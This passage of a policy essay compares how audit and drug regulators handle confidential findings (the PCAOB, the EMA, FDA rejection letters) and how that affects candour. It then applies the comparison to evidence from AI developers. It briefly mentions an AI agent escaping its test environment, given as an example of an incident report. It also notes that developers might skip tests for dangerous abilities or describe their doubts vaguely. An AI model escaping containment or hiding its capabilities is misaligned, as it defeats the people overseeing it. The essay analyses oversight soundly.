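American audit regulators use publicity as a threat. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, or PCAOB, inspects the firms that audit listed companies. By law, it keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality control private if the firm deals with them to the board's satisfaction within 12 months. PCAOB's *Remediation* explains that these criticisms go into a second part of each inspection report, which the board publishes only if the firm fails to fix the problems. According to PCAOB's *Board Statement Regarding Publication of Inspection Report Quality Control Criticisms*, publication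 means only that the firm did too little about those criticisms in those 12 months, and readers shouldn't use it to compare the firm with others.

The arrangement protects a firm from embarrassment for a while, but not from punishment. It doesn't directly test candour, because inspectors write the criticisms. But it gives a firm a reason to cooperate with an inspector who finds a weakness, which unconditional secrecy doesn't. With one change, it would suit faults that an AI developer can repair, such as a gap in its safeguards. Publishing the details of an unrepaired gap would help attackers, so the regulator should publish only the fact that a serious problem remained open.

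Companies kept applying to the European Medicines Agency after it began releasing their trial reports, but this is weak evidence that they stayed candid. A company can't sell a medicine across the EU without applying, so the number of applications mainly reflects how many medicines companies have ready to sell. Many companies also send the same trial reports to American regulators, so they can't easily write a more guarded version for Europe alone.

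The agency's long suspension of proactive publication would allow a better comparison. Researchers could check whether the reports companies wrote for publication were shorter or more evasive than those they wrote during the suspension. A large difference would be evidence for the companies' case, but a small one would be hard to interpret because people could still request reports during that time.

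The 2026 evidence from the United States comes from personal accounts. Eglovitch (2026), in *Expert*, reports that Eva Temkin, a lawyer at Arnold & Porter, told an industry meeting in June that she was already seeing "a lot of retrenchment" in companies' discussions with FDA, and that companies had become more worried about what the minutes of their meetings would record. Temkin asked what would stop FDA from disclosing other parts of an application if it could suddenly publish its rejection letters.

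Temkin isn't neutral, since she thinks publication of the letters is illegal and her firm advises drug companies. But her account is plausible, because companies have the most freedom over what to say in meetings. A company must submit its trial data, but it doesn't have to talk openly about a weak result. Her question also suggests that companies fear unpredictability as much as publication. FDA had changed its practice without a formal notice, and a company that doesn't know what the agency will publish next has to treat everything as public. A rule that made the letters public but kept the minutes confidential would probably restore some of the frankness.

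Analysts have noticed fuller company announcements since FDA began publishing the letters, which suggests that publication makes companies more candid. Both accounts may be accurate, because a company can become more honest in public, where someone can now check its statements, and more guarded in private. One of the analysts told BioSpace that companies remain "completely loath" to release meeting minutes.

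A regulatory consultant told BioSpace that companies would change how they write submissions, FDA would change how it writes letters, and people would forget the fuss within two years. The effect on FDA deserves more attention than it gets, because a reviewer who knows that investors will read a letter may leave out a doubt that would have been useful to the company.

### Which AI evidence is most at risk

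At least one AI developer has been more open with a reader bound by a nondisclosure agreement than with the public. During an outside review, Anthropic told METR, which had signed such an agreement, about flaws in its experiments that its public report had not mentioned. But METR can't fine Anthropic or stop a release, and it has admitted that it needs to stay on good terms with the companies. Anthropic might have told a regulator with those powers less.

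The candour argument is strongest for personal accounts of mistakes, such as an engineer's description of how an AI agent got out of its test environment, an interview with a worried employee, or a report of a near miss that nobody else noticed. The person giving such an account can easily leave out the important part without an official ever knowing. The aviation cases concern this kind of evidence, and they suggest that regulators should both keep it confidential and protect the people who provide it from punishment. California's and New York's laws on AI incidents require reports and keep them confidential, but they don't seem to promise that a failure won't count against those who report it.

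Removing names would protect an AI developer less well than it protects a pilot who reports to NASA, because there are only a few developers and hundreds of thousands of pilots. Delaying publication of the account by a year or two would help more, because by then the model would be out of use and the engineer would have less to fear.

The argument that publication makes companies less candid is weakest for results that the law requires in a fixed form, such as scores on tests that a regulator has chosen. The developer must run these tests and has little room to soften the scores.

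The effect of publication on candor is harder to judge for optional tests and written risk assessments. A developer that fears publication can choose not to test for a dangerous ability, or can describe its doubts vaguely. Secrecy would help only if the developer also trusted the regulator not to react harshly to bad news. For tests, a more reliable remedy is to make the important ones compulsory and add others as new dangers emerge. For written assessments, a regulator could ask the author's colleagues the same questions separately, as METR tried to do at Anthropic.
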